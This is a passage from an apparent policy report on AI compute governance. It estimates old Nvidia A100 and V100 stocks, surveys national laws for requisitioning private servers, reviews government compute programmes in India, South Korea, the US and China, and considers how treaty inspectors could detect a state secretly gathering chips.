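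Suppose the hyperscalers lose 15% of their chips a year while other owners lose 5%. After 4.8 years, the hyperscalers would have 46% of their original purchases instead of 78%, or about 345,000 chips. Their share of the world's stock would depend on what they did with the chips they retired. If they scrapped them, the world's stock would shrink too, and they would still hold 36% of it. If they sold them to other users, the stock would stay at 1.2 million and their share would fall to 29%. About 240,000 chips would then have moved to owners whom a government would find harder to identify.

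| Assumption | Hyperscalers' A100s | Share of the world's stock | Microsoft's A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 585,000 | 49% | 230,000 |
| Bought 30% of sales up to January 2022 | 480,000 | 40% | 190,000 |
| Bought 30% of sales up to the end of 2022 | 365,000 | 30% | 145,000 |
| Bought 70% of sales up to the end of 2022 | 745,000 | 62% | 295,000 |
| Scrapped 15% a year | 345,000 | 36% | 135,000 |
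| Sold 15% a year to other users | 345,000 | 29% | 135,000 |
| Bought 30% up to the end of 2022, then sold 15% a year | 215,000 | 18% | 85,000 |

The five companies' share ranges from 18% to 62%, so a negotiator shouldn't rely on the claim that they own half. The finding that one owner could supply 32,000 A100s is much safer. Microsoft still has more than twice that number in the last row, assuming its share of the five companies' purchases was about the same in the early years as in 2024.

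Of the two inputs, the original sales would be easier for a government to establish, because Nvidia and a few server makers should know who bought the early chips. Retirements are harder to check because each hyperscaler would have to show what it did with every chip it no longer has, and some buyers of those chips may have resold them.

### The V100s

The V100 stock is harder to divide among holders because there is no estimate of the hyperscalers' share, and the rental listings that might have helped estimate it are disappearing. About 300,000 V100s may survive, within a range of 110,000 to about 1 million. TOP500's June list includes 12,832 of them, in machines owned by Saudi Aramco, Total and Nvidia. The middle estimate of 300,000 is 23 times that number. Adding the 7,280 in Eni's HPC5, if it still runs, lowers the ratio to 15.

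An older Epoch AI series implies a larger stock, about 650,000 working V100s at the end of 2024. But its count for the V100 generation stays level over the last six quarters, even though its method assumes that chips last five years on average and most V100s were reaching that age. These late figures are probably too high, so they deserve less weight than the known retirements since then.

Those four owners have about 7% of the V100s. The five largest owners have at least that share, since a hyperscaler could have more than all four combined. Ownership was probably more concentrated in 2019, when Summit and Sierra, which have both since shut down, contained about 45,000 V100s between them. Oil companies have some of the remaining chips, and the rest are probably scattered among cloud providers, universities and second-hand buyers.

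A state would need about 79,000 V100s, or 26% of those that may survive, to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed. It would need 158,000, or 53%, by Epoch AI's rule. An owner with 19% of the surviving V100s, which is Microsoft's estimated share of A100s, would have about 58,000, so at least two large owners would have to contribute. China's estimated 30,000 to 60,000 would fall short even if Beijing collected every one. Saudi Aramco's Dammam-7, the largest V100 machine still on the list, has 7,912, so a state would need ten machines of that size to reach even the 79,000 figure.

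The V100s matter more if the limit on training compute is low. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10²⁴ operations. A thousand V100s, a third of 1% of the estimated stock, could perform that many in about six months at half of peak speed.

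## Legal texts: what powers states have to take or direct private computers

A government that knows which companies hold its country's A100s still needs legal authority to get the chips, unless the owners cooperate. Defense and emergency laws give states four different powers over private property:

- Taking title makes the state the permanent owner.
- Taking temporary use lets the state run or occupy the property for a time, while the owner keeps title.
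- A priority order makes a company serve the state before its other customers, under a paid contract.
- A reporting duty makes a company disclose what it has.

A state can requisition property by taking ownership of it or by taking only the use of it. A priority order may be more useful for AI training, because the cloud company's own engineers keep the servers running and the state doesn't have to move and set up the hardware itself. Legislators wrote most of these laws with food, vehicles and factories in mind, so how they apply to servers is often open to interpretation.

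### Priority orders in the United States

The main American law is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the President require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, and to perform it before any other. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose. Neither power requires a declared emergency.

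Officials call a priority contract a rated order. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* defines it as an order in support of an approved program, so an agency can't rate just any purchase. SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a chipmaker's guide for suppliers, describes two levels. A "DO" order takes priority over unrated work, and a "DX" order takes priority over both DO orders and unrated work. The supplier must accept a rated order unless it has one of a few permitted reasons to refuse, such as being unable to meet the delivery date.

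Commerce Department rules also let a company refuse an order for a service it doesn't perform, or for something it provides only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A cloud company that rents A100s to the public could hardly use either reason. Meta would have a better case for refusing because it uses its chips itself.

The Act doesn't mention cloud computing, but its definitions are broad. The U.S. Code defines "materials" to include components and products, which should cover servers. The definition of "services", reproduced by FindLaw, includes any effort needed for the use of a "critical technology item" or for other national defense programs, which seems to cover renting out servers and keeping them running. A "person" can be a state government or one of its agencies, so a state university could also receive an order.

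Rated orders are routine. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, counts more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about 360,000 a year. The Act doesn't require the government to announce each one. Federal contract awards normally appear in a public database unless they are classified.

Allocation goes further than priority orders because it can direct property that no government contract covers. In the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), the Commerce Department limited its use of allocation to cases where priority orders cannot meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. Allocation is also rarer and more visible. The government published the rule when it used allocation in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the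 country.

Readings of the Act differ on whether the government would have to show that A100s are scarce. Under the statute, the President must find that a material is scarce and critical before using these powers to control its general distribution in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an overview of a pending bill, describes this finding as a condition for any use of the priority powers. The statute's wording supports limiting the requirement to control of general distribution, and agencies could hardly have placed 2.5 million rated orders if each had needed such a finding. An order for 30,000 A100s would affect less than 5% of the estimated 635,000 in the United States, well short of controlling their general distribution. If every order did require the finding, the President would have to explain why a chip from 2020 was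 critical to national defense.

These powers are also temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. Congress has since extended the Act in short steps, and the latest stopgap law extends it to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). If the Act lapses again, agencies won't be able to issue new rated contracts. Haynes Boone thinks they could arguably still place rated orders under framework contracts that already carry a rating. A government could keep this option open by signing such a contract with each cloud company in advance.

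The U.S. House of Representatives' pending *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031, but would allow priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also put a one-year limit on controlling distribution in the civilian market. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. The emergency requirement may constrain a president less than it seems, because the United States has dozens of declared national emergencies in force at any time, including one on cyberattacks. Government lawyers could try to justify an order for computing under one of these without a new declaration.

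### Why a president can't simply seize servers

Title II of the original Defense Production Act gave the President the power to requisition property. He could take equipment, or the use of it, when the need was immediate and he had exhausted other means of getting it on fair terms. The government had to pay just compensation. Congress let Title II expire in 1953.

A president has a weak legal case for seizing private property without a statute. In April 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He didn't rely on Title II, which was still in force, because his lawyers considered its procedure too slow. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, finding that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote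 in a concurring opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and later courts have often followed that opinion.

A president who seized servers today could be in a worse legal position than Truman was when he seized the steel mills, because Congress has since dropped the requisition power altogether. His lawyers could argue that Congress let a law lapse without forbidding anything, and that Truman's case was about a domestic labor dispute, not a foreign military threat. They would probably lose, but the ruling might come after the servers had already been used. The government held the steel mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled. At half of peak speed, 30,000 A100s on one network could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in two and a half days.

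Two older laws still allow some takeovers. The Selective Service Act lets the President take possession of a plant whose owner refuses an order for articles or materials that the armed forces need. Computing time does not clearly fit the phrase "articles or materials". Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the government use or control facilities for wire communication after the President proclaims a state or threat of war. A data center is arguably such a facility, since customers reach it over a network, but its main business is computing.

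Whatever power it used, the government would have to pay. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use, and courts usually measure this by market value, or by rental value if the taking is temporary. Taking over a whole business can cost more. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner of a laundry the Army had taken over during the Second World War could also claim for customers lost in the meantime. A small GPU cloud that lost all its servers for a year could make a similar argument.

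The cloud provider's customers would have a weaker claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a company that lost its steel contract when the government requisitioned the supplier's output. The Defense Production Act also protects a supplier from damages claims if complying with an order under the Act makes it break a contract. A drug company that lost its reserved A100s might therefore get only a refund, and so have good reason to complain publicly.

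### The power to ask

The American government has much firmer authority to find out who owns the chips. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the President demand reports from any person, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must help administer the Defense Production Act or assess whether American industry can support national defense. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no other agency has adequate data.

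Anyone who willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is about the price of one A100, but a court can also order the company to answer and punish it for contempt if it still refuses.

The Defense Production Act's information power continues for two years after the Act expires, according to the provision's own wording. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) doesn't include it among the Act's four permanent provisions. A company might use that omission to challenge a demand for information made after a lapse.

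The government often announces its inquiries. According to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department surveyed about 500 manufacturing entities under the Act in November 2026. Federal law generally requires public notice before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. An agency that asked only Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which together may hold close to 40% of the world's A100s, would stay below that threshold.

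The confidentiality that protects companies could also hinder a treaty. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials can't disclose its answers unless the President finds that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of national defense. The US government could therefore compile a good register of A100s under existing law and still need a presidential finding, or a new statute, before showing it to foreign inspectors.

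President Joe Biden used the Act in October 2023 to order companies to report AI clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, including their locations. The order would have covered almost none of the old chips, because reaching that speed takes about 320,000 A100s in one data center with 16-bit numbers, or 160,000 with 8-bit numbers, and the largest known A100 cluster has 16,000. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the statutory power remains, and a new order could set the threshold at a few dozen chips.

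### Disagreement over using the Act for AI

Biden's order drew objections from conservative groups and some Republican lawmakers, who argued that Congress had meant the Act for directing production in a crisis, not for supervising a new technology. Defenders pointed to the wording of the Act's power to collect information, which covers studies of industry in peacetime. The defenders seem to have the better argument on an inventory of chips, since counting computing capacity is close to an ordinary industrial survey. Their case is weaker for detailed questions about how a company tests its models.

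Writers with quite different politics agree that the Act is broad. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for using an ever wider idea of national defense to turn the Act into a general tool of economic intervention. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026), the law professor Dan Farber finds that the Act seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed government control of the economy. Neither discusses old AI chips, but if they are right about the Act's breadth, a president would have little trouble presenting AI computing as a defense need.

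How far an order can go is more disputed. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act to make the AI developer Anthropic supply its models without the company's restrictions on military use. Lawyers disagreed about whether a priority order can change what a company sells and on what terms, or only who gets it first. The same question would arise if the government ordered a cloud company that rents A100s in groups of up to 500 to provide a single cluster of 10,000. The company could argue that it has never offered such a service.

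The Act is also better suited to building up computing than to limiting it. The government can use a priority order to make a company perform work, but the Act's wording doesn't provide for using one to keep chips switched off. Allocation might allow that, because it covers how facilities are used. The President would still have to argue that carrying out an arms-control agreement counts as national defense, which the statute defines as programs such as military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

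### China's mobilization law

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, has a chapter on requisitioning civilian resources. When the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, normally decides on full or partial mobilization, and the head of state issues the order. If the threat is direct and requires an immediate response, the government and the Central Military Commission can start the necessary measures themselves and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

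Once mobilization begins, governments from county level upward can requisition what they need if state reserves can't supply it in time. The law covers facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organizations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life, which clearly includes servers. The words "or use" would also make it easier to requisition Nvidia hardware that an internet company uses but another firm formally owns. A separate provision allows the state to control whole industries, including information networks, and this power could extend to cloud services.

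Under this procedure, the armed forces must submit a request to the local government, which requisitions the chips, registers them and gives the holder a receipt. The local government must return the chips after use and compensate the holder under state rules for damage and direct economic loss, which probably doesn't include lost profits. The National Defense Law, as revised in 2020, also allows the state to expropriate property permanently with fair and reasonable compensation.

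Chinese law generally lets owners sue over a requisition or the compensation for it, but courts can't hear cases about acts of state in national defense. So an owner might get a hearing about the compensation a county offered, but a challenge to the mobilization itself would almost certainly fail.

China also has less public options. Its mobilization law provides for regular peacetime surveys of resources the country could mobilize, which could include servers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 allows intelligence agencies to requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings without a mobilization order, and it requires citizens and organizations to keep intelligence work secret. An AI server probably does not count as communications equipment, but a company would be unlikely to contest a requisition on those grounds. The state also owns some data centers and has great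 informal influence over private ones, so it could probably do more than these laws provide for.

### France, Germany and Britain

France rewrote its requisition rules in its military planning law of August 2023. The Council of Ministers can now requisition people, goods and services by decree if a current or foreseeable threat endangers the essential activities of the nation, the population, the territory or the institutions of the state. It can also requisition them when a threat justifies carrying out France's international defense commitments. This wording easily covers servers and cloud services. An AI agreement might count as a defense commitment, depending on how its drafters described it.

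The French government must show that no other suitable means is available in time, and its measures must be proportionate. It pays for direct and material loss but not for lost profit. A company could ask an administrative judge for an urgent ruling, and in cases about fundamental freedoms the judge is supposed to rule within 48 hours.

Germany's Federal Requisitioning Act of 1956 allows authorities to demand the use, and in some cases the ownership, of movable property for purposes that include defense and averting a threat to the existence of the state. Parliament doesn't have to declare a state of defense first, but authorities can use the Act only if they can't meet the need in time by other reasonable means. Servers are movable property, but it's less certain that the Act covers cloud computing, because it lists the services that authorities can demand, and its drafters were thinking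 of work such as repairs and transport. The authority sends its demand to the holder of the property, who can challenge it in court. The German constitution requires any law that allows expropriation to provide for compensation.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations that allow officials to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". The government can do this if an emergency has occurred or is about to occur and existing laws may not be enough to deal with it. Human rights law still applies, and a court would be unlikely to accept the permanent seizure of valuable equipment without compensation. The regulations must go before Parliament as soon as practicable, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they last no more than 30 days, after which the government must make new ones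 to keep the powers.

| Law | Power | Servers and cloud services? | Declared emergency? | Publication? | Court challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act, priority orders | Serve the state first | Probably both | No | Not for each order | Yes |
| US Defense Production Act, allocation | Direct the use of goods, services and facilities | Probably both | No | Usually, for broad measures | Yes |
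| US Defense Production Act, Title II | Title or temporary use | Servers, until 1953 | Expired | Expired | Expired |
| US Defense Production Act, information power | Report | Both | No | Not for a few companies | Yes |
| US Communications Act, section 706 | Temporary use | Uncertain | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Yes | Yes |
| China's mobilization law, requisition | Temporary use | Servers; cloud through control of networks | Mobilization or a direct threat | Yes for a mobilization order; unclear for urgent measures | Mainly over compensation |
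| China's mobilization law, surveys | Report | Probably servers | No | No | Doubtful |
| France's rules of 2023 | Use of goods and services | Both | No, but a threat | Normally, by decree | Yes, quickly |
| Germany's Federal Requisitioning Act | Temporary use, sometimes title | Servers; cloud uncertain | No | Notice to the holder only | Yes |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Title or temporary use | Servers; probably cloud | An actual or imminent emergency | Yes, before Parliament | Yes |

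### A government that wants 30,000 A100s

Suppose the US government wants 30,000 A100s for a training run, and three cloud companies have 10,000 each, spread over several data centers. At the second-hand prices estimated earlier, $6,000 to $10,000 each, the chips are worth $180 million to $300 million. Renting them for a year would cost about $140 million at the November price of $0.534 per chip per hour.

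The government would need a new statute to take title to the chips. Congress would have to debate it, and its text would be public. If the President acted alone, the companies could sue within hours, as the steel companies did in 1952. The Defense Production Act has a fund for strengthening industry, but purchases under section 303 that exceed $50 million to meet one shortfall require an act of Congress. The plan would therefore become public before the government owned any chips, unless the companies agreed to sell and the government bought them quietly with money from a classified budget.

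Temporary use under the Communications Act would fail just as early, because it requires the president to proclaim war or the threat of war.

Priority orders are the most practical form of compulsion. The Defense Department could send each company a rated order for 10,000 A100s under an existing defense program, and classify the contract. If most of the chips were already rented out, with an average reservation of 250 chips, the companies would have to cut off about 120 customers at roughly the same time. They could cite the Act as their reason for breaking the contracts, or give no reason and risk lawsuits. In either case, the order would stay secret only if those 120 organizations, which had no security clearance and had just lost money, kept quiet.

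A patient government could avoid most of this by taking chips only as customers' contracts ended. It would then hardly need to compel the companies, since it could rent the same capacity as an ordinary customer. Investors might not notice, because the government's payments would replace the lost rent. A few contracting officials, company lawyers and engineers would still know. The order would also remain in the companies' files, where treaty inspectors with access to customer records could find it.

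Asking the companies what they have would be far easier to keep secret than taking anything. The government could send three demands for information, and the companies' answers could stay confidential. It would learn which buildings hold the chips and when each rental contract ends, which it would need to know to plan the slower approach.

In China, the same 30,000 chips would be about 12% of the A100s estimated to be in the country. A mobilization order would be obvious to foreign governments. If Beijing used the provision for urgent threats instead, local governments would still have to register the servers and issue receipts. For three companies with data centers in several provinces, this could involve dozens of officials. An informal request to the companies' chief executives would leave far fewer records.

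Britain would have to publish its regulations almost immediately, and they would expire within 30 days. That time limit protects owners more than it protects a treaty, because a training run of 10²⁴ operations could finish within the seven days Parliament has to approve the regulations.

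## Case records: governments that have rented, pooled or counted private chips

Governments can often use other people's computers by paying the owners or offering them something in return, without using compulsory powers. India, South Korea, the United States and China have set up programmes to do this, and their records are the best evidence of how long it takes and what it costs. Most of the chips in these programmes are newer than the A100.

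| Programme | Chips | Owner | Time from decision to first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's compute portal | Many types, including A100s but no V100s at launch | Private suppliers | About a year |
| South Korea's state purchase | H200s and B200s | Mostly the state | Almost a year |
| US research pilot | At first mostly V100s, in Summit | Public laboratories and companies | Within months |
| China's computing network | Many types, including Nvidia's and Huawei's | Existing owners | First provinces joined within three months; full platform due in 2028 |

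### India: renting from approved suppliers

The IndiaAI Mission, a national program that began in March 2024, set a target of 10,000 GPUs. The government invited cloud companies to apply for a list of approved suppliers instead of buying the GPUs itself. Ten of the 19 applicants passed the technical review, according to a February answer in the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025). They offered 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were already in place.

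The IndiaAI compute portal opened in March 2025 with 14,517 GPUs, a year after the IndiaAI Mission began. Most of the hardware already existed, so tendering and administration probably took up most of that year. Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal* reported that another 4,000 were on the way. The total has since grown to more than 38,000, according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*.

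The lowest bidder for each type of chip set the price, and other companies could join only if they matched it (NeGD, 2025). This brought the average price down to ₹115.85 an hour (about $1.35), which officials say is 42% below the market price. India's government also pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill (Rajya Sabha, 2025). Subsidizing 10,000 chips around the clock for a year at that average price would cost the government at most about $47 million.

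A price list from PIB, the government's press office, includes A100s. These are the lowest bids per chip, converted at 86 rupees to the dollar:

| What the user rents | Lowest bidder | On demand, per hour | 12-month contract, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100, 40 GB | E2E Networks | ₹136 ($1.58) | ₹81 ($0.94) |
| One A100, 80 GB | E2E Networks | ₹151 ($1.76) | ₹90 ($1.05) |
| Server with eight A100s, 40 GB | Locuz | ₹415 ($4.83) | ₹415 ($4.83) |
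| Server with eight A100s, 80 GB | Locuz | ₹519 ($6.03) | ₹519 ($6.03) |
| Server with eight H100 modules | E2E Networks | ₹170 ($1.98) | ₹130 ($1.51) |

An A100 cost about three times as much in a full server as on its own. The difference probably came from the supplier, since E2E charged the same for each H100 either way. Locuz also offered Trainium and Inferentia chips, which Amazon designs for its own cloud, so it was probably reselling Amazon's service. In that case, an inspector could not tell from the list of approved suppliers who owned the A100s.

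The official discounts look overstated. The list puts the market price of one H100 module at ₹480 an hour, but that of a server with eight at ₹11,208, or ₹1,401 per module. The rental prices are more reliable, and at those prices the A100 was a poor choice for training, because an H100 did about three times as much work for only 25% more than the cheapest A100. The portal still offered A100 servers in March 2026, at about ₹3,176 an hour, only 4% below the original price (IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*).

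### South Korea: buying chips for companies to run

South Korea's acting president, Choi Sang-mok, announced in February 2025 that the state would acquire 10,000 GPUs within the year (Fortune, 2025). Under an April plan by several ministries, cloud companies would buy the chips with public money and run them in their own data centers, while a state agency, NIPA, would own them (관계부처 합동, *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치*, 2025).

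In July, South Korea's science ministry chose three companies to install 13,136 chips for 1.46 trillion won (about $1.1 billion), according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). That is roughly $84,000 per chip, presumably including servers and networks.

| Company | Chips installed | State's share | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200s | 6,120 | 1,536 |
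| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200s | 2,296 | 760 |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200s | 2,040 | 384 |
| Total | 13,136 | 10,456 | 2,680 |

The ministry had hoped to start service in October 2025, but the first chips arrived in December. It then invited applications for 4,336 of them, with a deadline of January 28, 2026 (Asia Business Daily). Outside researchers therefore waited almost a year from the original announcement. By November 2026, a vice minister had said that all 10,000 chips had arrived and were in use (CNA, *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies*, 2026).

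Renting was faster, and the schedules of two programs suggest it took one to three months from choosing suppliers to first use. Under an older support program, officials chose private suppliers in January and February 2025 and began providing chips to users in April. Its call for suppliers, *2025년 고성능 컴퓨팅 지원사업*, included pairs of A100s and had a budget of up to 19.8 billion won (about $14 million). A second program was due to choose suppliers in March and April and start serving users in May.

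Renting was expensive, though. The April plan set aside 172.3 billion won to rent another 2,600 H100s and B200s, or about 66 million won each, compared with about 111 million won per chip to buy. Most of the rented chips were for a project that would switch to state-owned ones in 2026, so the government expected to pay around 60% of the purchase price for less than a year's use. These are budget figures, and the final bills may have been lower.

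In return for taking part, the companies kept 20% of the chips in the first purchase. In a second round, worth 2.08 trillion won, they will keep 3,328 of 9,704 chips, or 34% (Digital Today). A government that wanted private companies to host its A100s might have to make a similar offer.

Only 51.8% of 10,104 government-backed chips in South Korea were in use in September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. This could mean that half stood idle or that the average chip was busy half the time. *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (이, 2026) reports that the government now plans to reclaim chips whose use stays below 20% for two months in a row, after hearing the user's explanation. It can do this under the terms of its support, without an emergency law.

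### The United States: public machines and donated time

The US National Science Foundation launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. The pilot gives researchers time on machines that other organizations own. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated that the first six public systems had the computing power of about 5,000 H100s. CSET appears to have used the slower card version of the H100 for this comparison. Using the server version would give about 3,800.

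Summit provided 87.5% of this power, so the pilot began mainly with V100s. The government already owned them, and they were available only until Summit closed that November. Delta, the University of Illinois machine with more than 400 A100s, added about 4%.

Private partners contributed computing time, technology or services and kept their hardware. Nvidia promised $30 million of technology over two years. The GPU cloud Voltage Park offered one million H100 hours (NSF), equal to about 114 chips running for a year. Voltage Park has 24,000 H100s, according to the State of AI Report, so the offer equaled less than two days' use of its fleet. Running at half of peak speed, H100s could still perform 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations in those hours, more than the ceiling of 10²⁴ in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

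The NAIRR Pilot gave its first 35 projects access in the year it launched. Applicants who submit a request by the 15th of the month typically get a decision by the end of the next month, according to the pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They wait about six to eleven weeks from submission.

CSET used public project records to calculate that the pilot had allocated 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. But dozens of projects shared that total, and none could use all the machines.

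### China: selling idle capacity through a network

China had licensed more than 7,000 data centers by mid-2025, many running at only 20 to 30% of capacity (BTW Media). Officials responded by trying to connect buyers of computing with owners of idle machines. In May 2025 the industry ministry published a plan for common standards and identification systems (Gong, 2025, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*). Two months later, Reuters reported that the ministry was working with the three state telecom companies to link the data centers, and that the state planning agency was assessing the whole sector (Malay Mail, 2025).

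By August the first ten provinces had joined the national platform. That took only three months, but the provinces probably had local platforms already, and connecting those is much easier than rewiring data centers. China Daily describes a service that matches businesses in eastern China with idle computers elsewhere, while the owners keep their machines.

Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* identifies incompatible equipment and delays between distant sites as obstacles. Huawei's chips use different software from Nvidia's, so a customer can't easily run one job on both. Both obstacles matter less if each customer rents machines of one type at one site. The network could therefore help Beijing find idle A100s. But A100 prices in China have roughly tripled since the glut of 2025, so that glut is weak evidence that many are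 still idle.

### What governments have counted

South Korea's February 2025 plan, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안*, states that the country had about 2,000 H100s in 2023. It cites the government's survey of the AI industry for that year, but the footnote doesn't give the number of firms that answered or explain how officials estimated the rest. The plan also lists 880 H100s at one public data center in Gwangju. If those were already there in 2023, that site had more than two-fifths of the national total.

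About 81% of the GPUs in a later and much larger figure, 260,000, are purchases that companies have announced for themselves, according to 한 (2026), in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"*. The figure is therefore not a count of existing chips. The government counted chips as "secured" once it had signed a contract or placed an order, so a baseline declaration on that basis would include chips that had not arrived.

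Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT) explains its method more clearly in *「AI for Scienceを支える共用計算資源に関する整備計画等のアンケート調査」について* (2026). In May 2026 it sent a questionnaire about shared computing to 933 universities, colleges and research institutes, and 536 (57%) answered within five weeks. Counting separate replies from some departments, there were 544 responses, and 38 of them reported plans to upgrade, expand or build a system. The survey left out companies. A voluntary survey of private firms would probably miss a large share of their chips too, since 43% of institutions didn't answer a ministry that funds many of them.

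China's industry ministry counts total computing speed instead of chips. It reported 1,590 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) of AI computing for 2025, as cited in Newswav's *MIIT launches plan to boost computing power for SMEs, drive intelligent transformation* (2026). If the ministry used 16-bit speeds, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 2 million implied by Epoch AI's figures. But we can't work out the number of A100s from this total, because one modern chip can be as fast as several old ones.

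India's tender counted 14,461 private chips in place at the ten approved bidders. That count is partial because it leaves out other bidders' chips, and owners who didn't want to rent to the program had no reason to apply. None of these counts gives a national number of privately held V100s or A100s.

### Rented time and a single cluster

A thousand rented A100s spread across ten cities suit many small jobs better than they suit one large training run. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips work on different parts of the data, then exchange and average their results before the next step. If the exchange is slow, every chip waits.

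Take a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Suppose each training step covers four million tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the times are roughly:

- calculation on 1,000 A100s at half of peak speed: 11 seconds
- exchange in one cluster, with eight 200-gigabit network ports per server: 1.4 seconds
- exchange between ten sites on 10-gigabit lines: 200 seconds

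Each exchange involves about 140 GB of results, and to average them, each server or site must send nearly twice that amount. The scattered chips would spend about 95% of their time waiting, so a run that would take 74 days without delays would take about four years.

Faster lines, at 400 gigabits per second, would cut the exchange between sites to about five seconds. China had 14,060 network ports of that speed on its national backbone by June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*. A state that controls its telecom companies could perhaps connect ten data centers without moving any chips. Engineers could also let each site work alone for 100 steps between exchanges, which would make even the slow lines tolerable, though the resulting model might be worse.

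The physical work depends on where the chips start:

| Starting point | Work needed to make one cluster of 1,000 A100s |
|---|---|
| One supplier's cluster, already on a fast network | End other customers' jobs and change access in software |
| 125 servers in one building, on separate networks | Install switches and 1,000 cables from the servers, plus perhaps as many between switches |
| 125 servers in several cities | Lease very fast lines, or move the servers to a site with about 0.84 megawatts of power and install a network |
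| Loose A100 cards | Find compatible servers as well |

South Korea got single clusters by paying for new ones. NHN Cloud has a 510-server cluster with 4,080 B200s. NHN also has a cluster half that size, as does Kakao. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so NHN's larger cluster has the computing power of about 29,000 A100s.

India shows that renting can also work if a supplier already has a cluster. Sarvam, a start-up that the IndiaAI Mission chose to build an Indian language model, rents 4,096 H100s from Yotta, one of the approved suppliers, according to the State of AI Report. The rented chips are probably on one network, since Yotta has 8,192 H100s in its cloud.

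The American pilot had a large cluster, Summit, from the start. Researchers who wanted to use it had to propose projects that needed at least 20% of the machine, or about 5,500 V100s. Running at half of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 33 days, though the pilot's projects had only a limited share of Summit's time. China's platform helps customers find capacity but doesn't by itself combine separate data centers into one cluster.

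### From these programmes to old chips

A government that wanted A100s would avoid South Korea's ten-month wait for new hardware. If one company would rent out 1,000 of them on a fast network, the government could start within one to three months, judging by South Korea's rental programs. At India's on-demand prices, a 74-day run would cost about $2.8 million at the single-chip rate, which doesn't guarantee a usable cluster, or $8.6 million in Locuz's servers.

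Combining A100s from several owners would take longer, and none of the four programmes is a clear precedent for it. The programmes' costs also reflect dealing with willing owners who had spare chips or space.

These cases are poor evidence on secrecy because none of the governments was trying to hide anything. India published its suppliers and prices, South Korea announced the number of chips at each company, and the American pilot listed its projects. The governments needed publicity to attract bidders or users. A government with one secret project could negotiate privately with a single supplier and would need no outside applicants.

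A state with a programme like South Korea's might not bother with old chips. If 48% of South Korea's 7,848 allocated B200s were idle in September 2026, the idle chips had the computing power of about 27,000 A100s. The South Korean state already owned most of them and could reassign them under its own rules, but foreign inspectors would know from public announcements which buildings to visit.

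## What inspectors could notice if a state gathered old chips

Inspectors can visit and count the chips listed in a state's baseline declaration, but finding out whether the state left any out is much harder. If it omitted 32,000 A100s and later gathered them in one building, the declaration would not change, so inspectors would need independent evidence to detect this.

Estimates of the total stock are too rough to show whether a state has declared all its chips. The United States may have about 635,000 A100s, and 32,000 would be 5% of those. But estimates of surviving A100s worldwide range from 460,000 to 2.1 million. If the United States declared 600,000, an inspector with only these estimates couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

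### The nuclear precedent

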